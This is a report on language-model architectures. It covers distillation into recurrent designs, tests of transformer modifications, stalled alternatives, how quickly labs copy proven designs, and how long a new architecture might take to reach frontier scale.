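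A converted model also inherits choices that suit the old design better than the new one. For example, Qwen3 uses grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values. This does little harm to a transformer, which keeps every token in its cache, but recurrent heads that share keys and values write nearly the same things into their memories. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had to add small extra tables to make the heads differ again. Gaps in the source model's knowledge also carry over, and distillation doesn't train the student to do better than its teacher. When converted models beat their sources, as Jet-Nemotron and the Priming hybrids did, extra training data is the most likely cause.

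Distillation is the only option for a design that shares no parts with the transformer. It works between unrelated networks. The best version of Meta's DeiT, a vision transformer, learned from a convolutional network, and convolutional ConvNeXt models have learned from the vision transformer DINOv3. *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) describes a way to pass on more than the final outputs. A small extra network translates the transformer's attention information into a form that a Mamba model can train on, and developers discard the extra network afterwards. This method helped most when training data was limited.

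Removing attention remains difficult even when the rest of the model stays the same. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) notes that simple distillation into attention-free Mamba models had failed to preserve the teacher's performance. It proposes a better starting point for the new layers, tested on models of about a billion parameters with 10 billion tokens. A network that could not copy any of the teacher's parameters would have to start from random ones and learn everything from the teacher's outputs. The teacher might still reduce the training needed, but nobody has published a language model with billions of parameters and an unrelated architecture that was trained this way for close to 1% of the original cost.

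## Which promising architectures never reached frontier scale?

A history of successful architectures can't show how often promising ones fail. Two lists that researchers made in 2020 and 2021, before anyone knew which designs would last, help answer that question. Together they contain about 45 ideas for improving the transformer. GPT-3 already used two of them, and published models trained with at least as much compute as GPT-3 have since used five more. No idea on either list has replaced the transformer.

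### Fifty-one variants in one program

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, wanted to know why so few published changes to the transformer had spread. They worked at Google and started from a transformer with an encoder, a decoder and 223 million parameters. They then tested 51 variants of it in the same program:

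- Change one part, and keep either the parameter count or the amount of arithmetic about the same.
- Pre-train on about 34 billion tokens of web text.
- Fine-tune on language understanding, summarising and answering questions.
- Separately, train from scratch to translate English into German.
- Leave the other settings, such as the learning rate, almost entirely alone.

Only 15 of the 51 variants ended pre-training with a lower loss than the baseline, and only six beat it on all five measures. The table shows some of the results.

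| Variant | Pre-training loss | Language understanding | Summaries | Questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.5 | 17.9 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.4 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.3 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 26.8 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.1 | 14.1 | 19.1 | 23.9 |

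The six winning variants represent three ideas: gated activation functions (SwiGLU and two close relatives), RMSNorm, and two versions of mixture-of-experts layers. Large models later adopted all three ideas. The test used roughly half of GPT-1's training compute per variant, so a small experiment was enough to identify them.

The test was not entirely independent of what happened next, though. Noam Shazeer, who had introduced SwiGLU and co-invented the expert layers, was one of its co-authors, and Narang and Chung later helped write the paper on PaLM, the first very large model with SwiGLU. RMSNorm's advantage also depended partly on the position encoding. With a different one, it still had a lower loss than the baseline but scored slightly worse on all three fine-tuning tasks.

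Mistakes in the code could have made good ideas look bad, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check their versions. The six who replied found no errors. Narang and colleagues concluded that many improvements depend on the details of the code in which they were first tested. Most of the changes that helped were small, added parameters, slowed the model, or came from the codebase used for the tests.

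### Seventeen ways to make attention cheaper

The other list comes from *Efficient Transformers*, a 2020 survey by Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, also at Google. It covers 17 designs, most of which aim to avoid comparing every token with every other. Some compare each token only with its neighbours or with tokens at fixed intervals, others learn which tokens to compare, and a few approximate the whole table of attention weights with something smaller.

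In a December 2021 update, Tay and colleagues wrote that none of these designs had become standard. Linear attention had trouble matching ordinary attention on common tests, and many of the designs were no faster on short texts. Some needed special code that wouldn't run on Google's chips. Training a linear-attention model to predict the next word could be several times slower than training an ordinary transformer, because the program had to read each text from left to right.

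Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a descendant of linear attention in most of its layers, about six years after the idea was introduced. In 2021, linear attention would have counted as an architecture that failed to reach frontier scale.

In the table, an idea counts as used if it appears in a published model trained with at least as much compute as GPT-3. For the Google test, the table merges versions of the same idea and leaves out settings such as depth, which reduces 51 variants to about 30 ideas.

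| List | Ideas | Already in GPT-3 | Used since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | about 30 | GELU | SwiGLU, RMSNorm, expert layers |
| Tay and colleagues | 17 | Sparse Transformer | linear attention, Longformer's sliding window |

Some layers of Google's Gemma models use Longformer's attention window, in which a token attends only to recent tokens. About one in nine of the ideas that GPT-3 lacked has therefore reached GPT-3's scale.

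Counting close relatives would raise the total from five to ten. Performer is a variant of linear attention, and K3's Attention Residuals resemble transparent attention, which gives learned weights to the outputs of earlier layers. The Reformer and the Routing Transformer learned which tokens to compare, and some of the newest models also do this, but with different methods. The Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly, also has a modern descendant.

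Closed labs may be using more of the 45 ideas than outsiders know. But an idea had to be fairly well known to get onto either list, so the success rate for all published ideas is probably much lower than one in nine. The lists also provide little evidence about whole-architecture replacements, because all seven ideas in large models are modifications to existing architectures, as are most of the 45.

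### The 2026 repeat

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the Google experiment with newer modifications in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained each of 19 modified transformers, with 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 tests. Their baseline already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm.

Of the 19 changes, six seemed to help, six hurt and seven made no measurable difference. Only two of the improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised the average from 48.3% to 49.2%. HybridNorm, which changes where the model normalises, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

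Two of the changes that did badly are used in some of the largest open-weight models. Attention Residuals lowered the average score by 6.1 points, but Moonshot uses them in K3. Hyper-connections lowered it by 2 points and made training collapse at 3 billion parameters, but DeepSeek V4 uses a more constrained version. These small tests are weaker evidence against the designs than they seem, because Zhao and colleagues tuned nothing for individual designs and their program couldn't reproduce the full mixing that hyper-connections need. They also suggest that both ideas may help only in much larger models.

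Small gains vanish at larger scale for several reasons. Some were never real. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining the same baseline from different random numbers changed its average score by about 0.2 points, so they treat gains below about 0.5 as noise. If 19 useless changes are tested at the usual significance threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one looks significant. Inventors also tend to tune their own design more carefully than the one they compare it with. Other gains are real but shrink as the model grows, or come with instability that appears only in deeper networks. Loss can also be a poor guide to test performance. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered test scores by 16 points.

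### Nine stalled designs

Several proposed designs went beyond improving a single component. The table gives the largest publicly known version of each, including descendants where the original was absorbed into another design.

| Design | First paper | Largest known version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | October 2014 | about half a million parameters | absorbed in part |
| Capsule network | October 2017 | 8 million in the first paper, and small since | abandoned |
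| Neural ODE | June 2018 | Movie Gen Video, 30 billion (descendant) | absorbed in part |
| Universal Transformer | July 2018 | Ouro, 2.6 billion (descendant) | still waiting |
| Reformer | January 2020 | research models only | abandoned |
| Performer | September 2020 | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion (relative) | absorbed in part |
| Hyena | February 2023 | Evo 2, 40 billion (hybrid, for DNA) | absorbed in part |
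| RetNet | July 2023 | 6.7 billion | absorbed in part |
| xLSTM | May 2024 | 7 billion | still waiting |

### Abandoned: capsules and hashing

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton designed capsule networks to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. A capsule is a vector whose length gives the probability that a part is present and whose direction describes the part's position and shape. Each capsule predicts the outputs of capsules in the next layer, and the network combines these predictions over a few rounds, giving more weight each time to those that agree.

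A capsule network misread 0.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. But on small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as that of convolutional networks when researchers first tried them on that dataset. The repeated voting between capsules also ran slowly on GPUs. Hinton proposed a related design called GLOM in 2021, without any experiments.

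Google's Reformer sorted tokens into buckets with a hash function that gives similar queries and keys the same label, then compared tokens only within each bucket. Google said it could handle a million words on one chip with 16 GB of memory. Large models never adopted the hashing, but they have returned to the goal of comparing each token with only some of the others. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro replaced K3's 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones, in which a small learned indexer picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query.

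### Absorbed: memory, equations and long filters

The Neural Turing Machine, by Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka at DeepMind, gave a network a separate table of memory to read from and write to. It learned to copy and sort lists from examples, and could copy lists much longer than the ones in its training. To write, it changed each row M(i) of the table in two steps combined into one formula:

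M(i) ← M(i) × (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

Here w(i) is how strongly the write affects row i, e is how much to erase and a is what to add. If a row holds 10 and the network writes 3 with w = 1 and e = 1, the row becomes 3. DeltaNet's overwriting gave the same result in the earlier linear attention example. The lookup is still used too, since the network found rows by comparing a key with each one and applying softmax, much as attention does. The separate table probably lost to the transformer because a transformer keeps its earlier tokens as memory, so it doesn't have to learn what to write down.

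Neural ODEs, from Ricky Chen and colleagues at the University of Toronto, started from the residual path. If each layer adds a small change f(h) to its input h, a very deep network approximates a differential equation:

dh/dt = f(h, t)

A neural ODE uses a standard numerical solver, which can take as many steps as it needs, and training doesn't have to store the result of each one. On handwritten digits, a neural ODE matched an ordinary residual network (0.42% error against 0.41%) with about a third of the parameters. But the solver tended to need more steps as training went on, which made the method slow.

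The idea is now common in image and video generation, where removing noise along a fixed path amounts to solving such an equation. Chen co-wrote the 2022 paper on flow matching, which trains these models without running the solver. Meta used this method for Movie Gen. Liquid AI, an MIT spin-off, also began with networks based on differential equations, but now releases small models that combine short convolutions with attention. The largest in Raschka's gallery has 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active.

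Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere developed Hyena, which replaced attention with convolution filters as long as the text. A small network generates the filters, so the parameter count doesn't grow with length. They reported that Hyena matched a transformer with 20% less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and ran 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000. They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

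Hyena's biggest success came in biology, where sequences are extremely long. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, combines Hyena-style convolution with a few attention layers. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times GPT-3's compute. Most accounts of architectures that failed to scale omit Evo 2 because it isn't a language model.

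RetNet's paper, from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, called it a successor to the transformer. It is linear attention with a memory that fades at a fixed rate:

Sₜ = γ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

RetNet stopped at 6.7 billion parameters. Its layers multiply stored values by a fixed factor, γ, at each new token. If γ is 0.9, a value of 10 fades to about 3.5 after ten more tokens, whatever those tokens are. Mamba-2 and Kimi Delta Attention kept the fading but made its rate depend on the text. A RetNet layer can process a whole text at once for training, one token at a time for writing, or blocks of tokens for long inputs. Moonshot's block-by-block program for K3 works on much the same principle as the third mode.

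### Still waiting: loops and LSTMs

The Universal Transformer applies the same block repeatedly, so it can do more computation without more parameters. The paper that introduced it reported that it beat an ordinary transformer of the same size at translation by 0.9 BLEU points. Narang and colleagues found that their version did worse than the baseline transformer, even though it did about four times as much arithmetic. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two improved on their first result. The best one, which improved partly because it used fewer loops, still had a higher loss than the baseline at an early checkpoint (2.265 compared with 2.182).

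Looped models returned in October 2025 with Ouro, from ByteDance and academic partners. Its developers trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and reported that these matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Looping reduces memory use more than computation. With four passes per token, the larger version took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than GPT-3 but a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Nobody has published a looped model near frontier scale, so it is unknown whether the advantage grows or shrinks with size.

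xLSTM, from Hochreiter's group, gives the LSTM a memory table like linear attention's and gates that can change more sharply. Its 7-billion-parameter version trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. The case for it is fast, cheap text generation, and hybrid models now offer much of that while keeping some exact recall. A lab would need a reason to give up attention completely, and xLSTM hasn't provided one so far.

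### Challengers in 2026

The start-up Pathway is working on what it calls post-transformer models. In an interview (Lorica, 2026, *What Comes After Transformers?*), its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argued that transformers handle time badly and can't learn from experience. She also thinks that writing out reasoning in words is inefficient, and Pathway's models reason in lists of numbers instead.

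Pathway's latest model, BDH-CQ, has 150 million parameters, about as many as GPT-1. Pathway tested it on ARC-AGI, a 2019 set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The company says the model costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. The result is interesting for such a small model, but it is weak evidence of how the design would do as a large language model, because the puzzles involve no language and don't need much of the knowledge that a general-purpose model has.

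Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested its Mobius design at a larger scale. In an ordinary transformer, each feed-forward layer holds its own store of knowledge, which a token can reach only as it passes through that layer. If the model fails to retrieve something it needs, it has to write another token and start again from the first layer. Mobius puts all the stores into one pool that every attention layer can use.

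The laboratory trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch and made a 35-billion-parameter one by continuing to train an existing model. 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports these results:

- Mobius needed 60% as much data as a transformer to reach a similar score on MMLU.
- It was nearly four times as efficient at answering questions, with no loss of accuracy.
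- It did twice as well on some small artificial tasks that require combining separate facts.

These are all the team's own figures. Some of the efficiency gain probably comes from shorter written reasoning, which could also result from the extra training. At 35 billion parameters, the model is large for a new design. The team has released its code and a technical report, so other labs can check the claims.

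Core Automation has the best-known founders but has shown the least so far. Jerry Tworek led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (机器之心, 2026, in Chinese) describes their plans. Tworek wants a model that keeps learning after its release without forgetting what it knew. Today's models can use new information only while it is in the conversation, unless a lab fine-tunes them, which takes a lot of data and can damage old skills.

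Anil also criticizes the transformer's limited depth. A transformer passes each token through between a few dozen and a hundred layers, then has to produce an output. Models get more steps by writing out their reasoning one token at a time, which Anil regards as a patch for a missing feature. Looped models like Ouro are one attempt to add that feature.

Neither founder insists on dropping the transformer entirely, and Anil says a design that runs badly on real hardware has no practical value. The company therefore puts its architecture, training and systems engineers on one team. It had not presented a model or test result by August 2026.

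Thinking Machines Lab took a more conservative route with its model Inkling. According to Raschka, Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters and a few unusual parts, including short convolutions.

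## How quickly do other labs follow once an architecture is proven?

DeepMind finished training a better language model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but Meta took 23 months to release a deliberate copy of it. Newer designs have spread at a similar pace. In five cases between 2020 and 2026, the third lab to adopt a design was using it in a large model 7 to 14 months after the first. These figures cover only labs that publish their designs, and most leading labs no longer do.

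### When the copies of GPT-3 were really finished

Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced how models like GPT-3 spread. Developers often announce a model long after they finish it, so Cottier estimated when each training run had ended.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Finished training | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 |
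|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | October 2019 | May 2020 | – |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | December 2021 | better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 billion | by May 2021 | May 2021 | possibly equal |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | June 2021 | August 2021 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | July 2021 | October 2021 | better |
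| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | November 2021 | April 2022 | much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | May 2022 | similar |

DeepMind finished Gopher five months before Naver announced its model but kept Gopher secret for a year, so in the summer of 2021 Naver appeared to outsiders to be the first to match GPT-3. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner than it did, and that OpenAI held back GPT-3 for about four months.

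Naver was therefore the third lab, 12 months after the GPT-3 paper, though this depends on how good its model, HyperCLOVA, was. Estimates of HyperCLOVA's training compute range from about a sixth of GPT-3's to somewhat more. If the lowest estimate is right, AI21 Labs was third, after 13 months. Huawei and several partners had trained PanGu-alpha, a 207-billion-parameter Chinese model, by about October 2020, but it used around a sixth of GPT-3's compute and probably fell clearly short of GPT-3.

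The transformer had been public since 2017, so none of these labs had to learn a new architecture. They were copying OpenAI's decision to train a transformer at that size, which makes the case better evidence of how quickly labs follow an expensive bet than of how quickly they adopt an unfamiliar architecture.

### What slowed the copies and what sped them up

Cottier found that compute cost was the biggest obstacle. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million (90% confidence interval: $5 million to $33 million), and the whole project cost about $49 million including experiments. Meta's OPT-175B was cheaper, at about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total, mainly because it used Nvidia's newer A100 chips. For a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

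Expertise was the second obstacle. A team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters, and engineers who could keep large clusters running made up about 40% of it. A larger compute budget could partly make up for less skill. Four people with that experience could have copied GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $10 million of compute, but with $2 million only a handful of top labs could have done it.

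DeepMind and Google had the chips, money and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but according to Cottier they lacked the insight that it would be useful and that making it bigger would reliably make it better. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. DeepMind was faster, partly because it had already begun work on larger language models. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, said that this work started soon after his move and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward both companies' work by six months, but his estimate ranges from one month to 18 months.

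Meta released OPT-175B 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, but about 17 of those months had passed before it started the project. The project took 78 days from its start to the end of training, and training took 33 of those days.

Publicity did the most to speed up copying. This publicity peaked some time after the GPT-3 paper came out, when people began using Twitter to show what the model could do. Donated compute helped smaller groups. The cloud company CoreWeave gave the research collective EleutherAI free use of its GPUs, and French research agencies paid for about €3 million of computing for BLOOM, an openly available model. Free software also helped, especially Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which Meta and AI21 Labs used.

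Published details helped other labs less than one might expect. Knowing all of a model's settings saves a lab that copies it about 8% of the total compute cost. The lack of open training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by about two months, so a rich lab loses little time when a rival withholds its code.

Many of these numbers are rough guesses, and Cottier warns that the estimates often span a factor of ten and come from one narrow group of models.

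### Newer designs, lab by lab

The table applies the same test to later designs. It includes only published models with at least 50 billion parameters and measures time from the first such model, except for LatentMoE, which it measures from Nvidia's paper.

| Design | First lab | Second lab | Third lab | Months to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model of GPT-3's size | OpenAI, May 2020 | DeepMind, December 2020 | Naver, May 2021 | 12 |
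| Attention-recurrence hybrid | AI21 Labs, March 2024 | MiniMax, January 2025 | Tencent, March 2025 | 12 |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Huawei, May 2025 | Moonshot, July 2025 | 14 |
| Large MoE on DeepSeek-V3's pattern | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Huawei, May 2025 | Moonshot, July 2025 | 7 |
| LatentMoE | Nvidia, January 2026 | Moonshot, July 2026 | Meta, October 2026 | 9 |

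Five cases and a hand-picked threshold aren't enough to establish a trend, but they show no sign that labs copied designs much faster in 2025 than they copied GPT-3 in 2021.

Other labs were slow to adopt MLA, which shrinks the memory a model needs for long texts. DeepSeek-V2 showed in May 2024 that it worked in a model with 236 billion parameters, but no other lab published a large model with it for a year. Huawei and Moonshot then did so, five and seven months after DeepSeek-V3, most likely because they wanted that model's whole design, which included MLA. By late 2026 Raschka counted 36 models with MLA or a close variant, including ones from Mistral, Ant Group and the Chinese lab Zhipu, though many of the 36 are versions of the same few models. But Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, both from 2025, stayed with grouped-query attention.

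Google had trained larger MoE models than DeepSeek-V3 as early as 2021, but with fewer, larger experts per layer. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, places DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 on one main line of design. All three send each token to a few of many small experts, though they differ in how they balance load and whether they have a shared expert.

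Hybrids spread less smoothly. Nvidia released a large one in April 2025, Alibaba in September and Moonshot in October. A month is too short for Moonshot to have copied Alibaba, and both labs had built on Gated DeltaNet, published in December 2024. MiniMax, the second lab to build a large hybrid, dropped the design the same month Moonshot adopted it. Two larger hybrids, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Ant Group's Ling 2.5, came out one day apart in February 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*), and Kimi K3 followed five months later.

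The gap was even shorter for models above two trillion parameters. Tunguz (2026) dates Moonshot's release of K3, with 2.8 trillion, to July 16, 2026, and Alibaba's preview of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 to July 19. Training runs this big take months, so neither lab can have been reacting to the other's release. Wallstreetcn concludes from its analysis of K3 that such models now have a reusable recipe. Many of its steps are several years old. In 2021, for example, Nvidia ran trial training steps of a trillion-parameter dense model on 3,072 A100 chips. In early September, K3 was the only open-weight model above two trillion parameters in Raschka's gallery, so there is no release date yet for a third lab.

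### How a design travels

Papers carry most of the detail. South Korea's A.X K2, from August 2026, shows how much a lab can take from them.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2024 | July 2025 | August 2026 |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers per token between layers | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Experts per layer (active) | 256 (8) | 384 (8) | 256 (8) |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 64 |

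A.X K2 has the same depth, width and number of experts as DeepSeek-V3. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* attributes the choice of 64 attention heads to Moonshot's published experiments, and the gate on each head's output to another paper. A lab that copies tested proportions doesn't have to repeat many of the small training runs used to find them.

Open weights let a company adopt an architecture faster, because it can skip pre-training. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, had released Ember-1 by late September 2026, about ten weeks after K3. Raschka (2026), in *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, describes its architecture as inherited from K3, including the recurrent layers and the attention over earlier blocks. Fireworks probably started from K3's weights. The release spreads the design to another company's product, but it doesn't show that Fireworks could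 train such a model from scratch.

Published code matters most when a design runs badly on standard software. DeepSeek released its fast GPU code for MLA in February 2025, nine months after the first MLA paper and five months before Kimi K2. Moonshot also published FlashKDA, the code for K3's recurrent layers. Such code helps only labs with the right chips. Huawei trains on its own Ascend chips, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes simulating many model shapes to find one that balanced arithmetic, memory and communication on them. The chosen design had small experts and a low share of them active, similar to DeepSeek's. The model came out two months before Kimi K2, so the lack of ready-made code evidently didn't hold Huawei back for long.

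Designs also spread when researchers change labs. Irving brought knowledge of OpenAI's plans for large language models to DeepMind before GPT-3 was public, and in 2021 several contributors to the GPT-3 paper left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Nobody has measured how much time such moves save, but it could be a lot, because former employees also know which experiments failed, and papers rarely report those.

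The last channel is simply the knowledge that something works. A rival can learn this from a product without seeing any paper or code, and Google's slow response to GPT-3 suggests that this knowledge can be what a well-equipped lab is missing.

### The gap between open and closed models

People often use the gap between the best open-weight and closed models to measure how fast ideas spread. Estimates of this gap range from about three to ten months.

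*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among the flagship models Raschka lists, the lag at release ranged from 64 days for K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, so there is no steady trend.

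Epoch AI estimates from its own index that open models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026, up from an earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds the largest gap. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. The difference may mean that open developers train harder for the public tests. If so, the other estimates are probably too low, since they rely heavily on well-known benchmarks.

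A gap in capability is a poor measure of a gap in architecture, because many other things affect a model's scores. For example, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and the closed GPT-5 two days later. They scored 140.8 and 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, a gap slightly larger than the eight-point average between open and closed models. OpenAI knew its own designs, so a lack of architectural knowledge can't explain the difference. GPT-5 probably used over ten times as much training compute, though Epoch AI marks that figure as speculative.

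Comparing training compute doesn't settle the matter either. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 on the same index, and Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4, a difference within the margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 86 times as much training compute. K2.5's architecture could explain some of that difference, but so could better data and training on the outputs of stronger models, which copies their skills without revealing their architecture.

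Closed labs may also have advantages that other labs can't copy from a paper. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their many users. Access to chips is another advantage. The Wallstreetcn analysis estimates that Moonshot has thousands of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 but no large supply of the newest rack-sized systems. Moonshot could therefore be months behind a closed lab even if it knew every detail of that lab's architecture.

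### What secrecy does to the record

In all of Cottier's cases, the developers published their architecture and training settings, sometimes after a delay. Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed. Within a few months, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture. A rival now has to rediscover an unpublished design, hire someone who knows it, or wait for an open lab to publish something similar. Cottier guesses that other labs would have needed about six more months to find the same results if the GPT-3 papers had never come out.

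Secrecy also makes the dates in the table unreliable. If GPT-4 was a very large MoE model, as SemiAnalysis reported, then OpenAI was using one in March 2023, 21 months before DeepSeek-V3, and the real time to a third lab could be much longer than seven months. If a closed lab adopted MLA in the summer of 2024 and never mentioned it, the real time for MLA would be shorter than 14 months.

Measurements of the open-closed gap have the same problem. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as DeepMind did with Gopher, which it kept private for a year.

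## Would a new architecture reach frontier scale faster today?

A rival lab copies a design that already works in a large model, a stage the transformer took 35 months to reach. People who expect something better than the transformer disagree about whether it would take as long. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks most of the transformer's 35 months went to scaling up, which labs have now done. Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of AI that would need very little compute or further work. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others expect any new approach to start out poor and improve through many small steps.

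### Alexander's case for a short lag

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander replies to people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander estimates when one might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The forecast is weak because it uses only the transformer's age, but it shows that needing a new paradigm doesn't have to mean waiting decades.

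Five years passed between the transformer paper and ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that a successor to the transformer could scale faster. Labs spent most of those five years scaling up, and they now have the compute. A lab willing to bet on a paradigm discovered in 2030 could quickly use it to train a full-size model.

Training compute grew about 14,000-fold between the transformer paper and GPT-3. But the richest companies already had enough chips in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero's training compute reached GPT-3's order of magnitude. They were waiting for better software and for evidence that a bigger language model was worth the money. A new architecture could use the existing chips and probably some of the software, but companies would still need evidence that scaling it up was worth the money.

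### How long is the wait for compute?

Suppose a team has tested a new design in a run of 10^23 FLOP, about what xLSTM's largest version used, and a frontier run takes 10^27, close to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. The gap, G, is 10,000. If the compute available for the design grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

t = ln G / ln g

because g multiplied by itself t times has to equal G. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, this comes to 9.21 / 1.61, or about 5.7 years.

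That answer assumes that no one can give the design more than 10^23 FLOP. G should be the compute needed divided by the compute already available. For a lab that has just finished a run of 10^27 FLOP, G is 1, and since ln 1 = 0, there is no wait. The table also shows cases in between and a slower growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's total stock of compute up to mid-2025.

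| Compute already available for the new design | Gap to 10^27 FLOP | Wait at fivefold growth | Wait at 2.2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 10,000 | 5.7 years | 11.7 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1 | none | none |

By the same formula, going from the 2017 translation model to GPT-3 would have taken 5.9 years at fivefold annual growth, but it took 2.9. The compute used in transformer training runs grew about 26-fold a year, which was possible only because much bigger machines already existed.

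Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre today has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second, about 30% of its peak, the site could do 10^27 FLOP in 26 days. But no lab leaves such a site idle, so training a new architecture there would displace training for an existing one or the service that earns the lab's money.

### What remains when the chips exist

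A lab that has the compute and has decided to try a new design still has several jobs to do:

- Test runs at rising sizes. Some problems appear only in large models. Google's vision transformers diverged at around eight billion parameters, for example.
- Kernels, the low-level programs that run each operation on a chip. Moonshot had to write its own for K3's recurrent layers.
- Tuning. The best learning rate, starting values and balance of parameters to data may all differ from the transformer's.
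- The final training run, followed by the further training that turns it into a product.

The time on the chips is easy to estimate. The table covers runs larger than the 10^23 FLOP test, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in tenfold steps, again at 30% of peak speed. The chip counts are assumptions.

| Run (FLOP) | H100 equivalents | Days of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 50,000 | 8 |
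| 10^26 | 100,000 | 39 |
| 10^27 | 500,000 | 77 |

The four runs take about four months one after another. Researchers also need time between runs to find out what went wrong, which is much harder to estimate. Moonshot got from Kimi Linear to K3 in under nine months, but K3 probably wasn't a frontier run and kept most of the transformer's parts. A year seems a reasonable guess for a design that keeps as much of the transformer as K3 did, in a lab that has already decided to use it.

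The final training run could get longer. Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a lab that started later would do better with improved chips and algorithms. Frontier training times are on course to reach that limit around 2027. Frontier scale would also grow about fivefold during a year of preparation.

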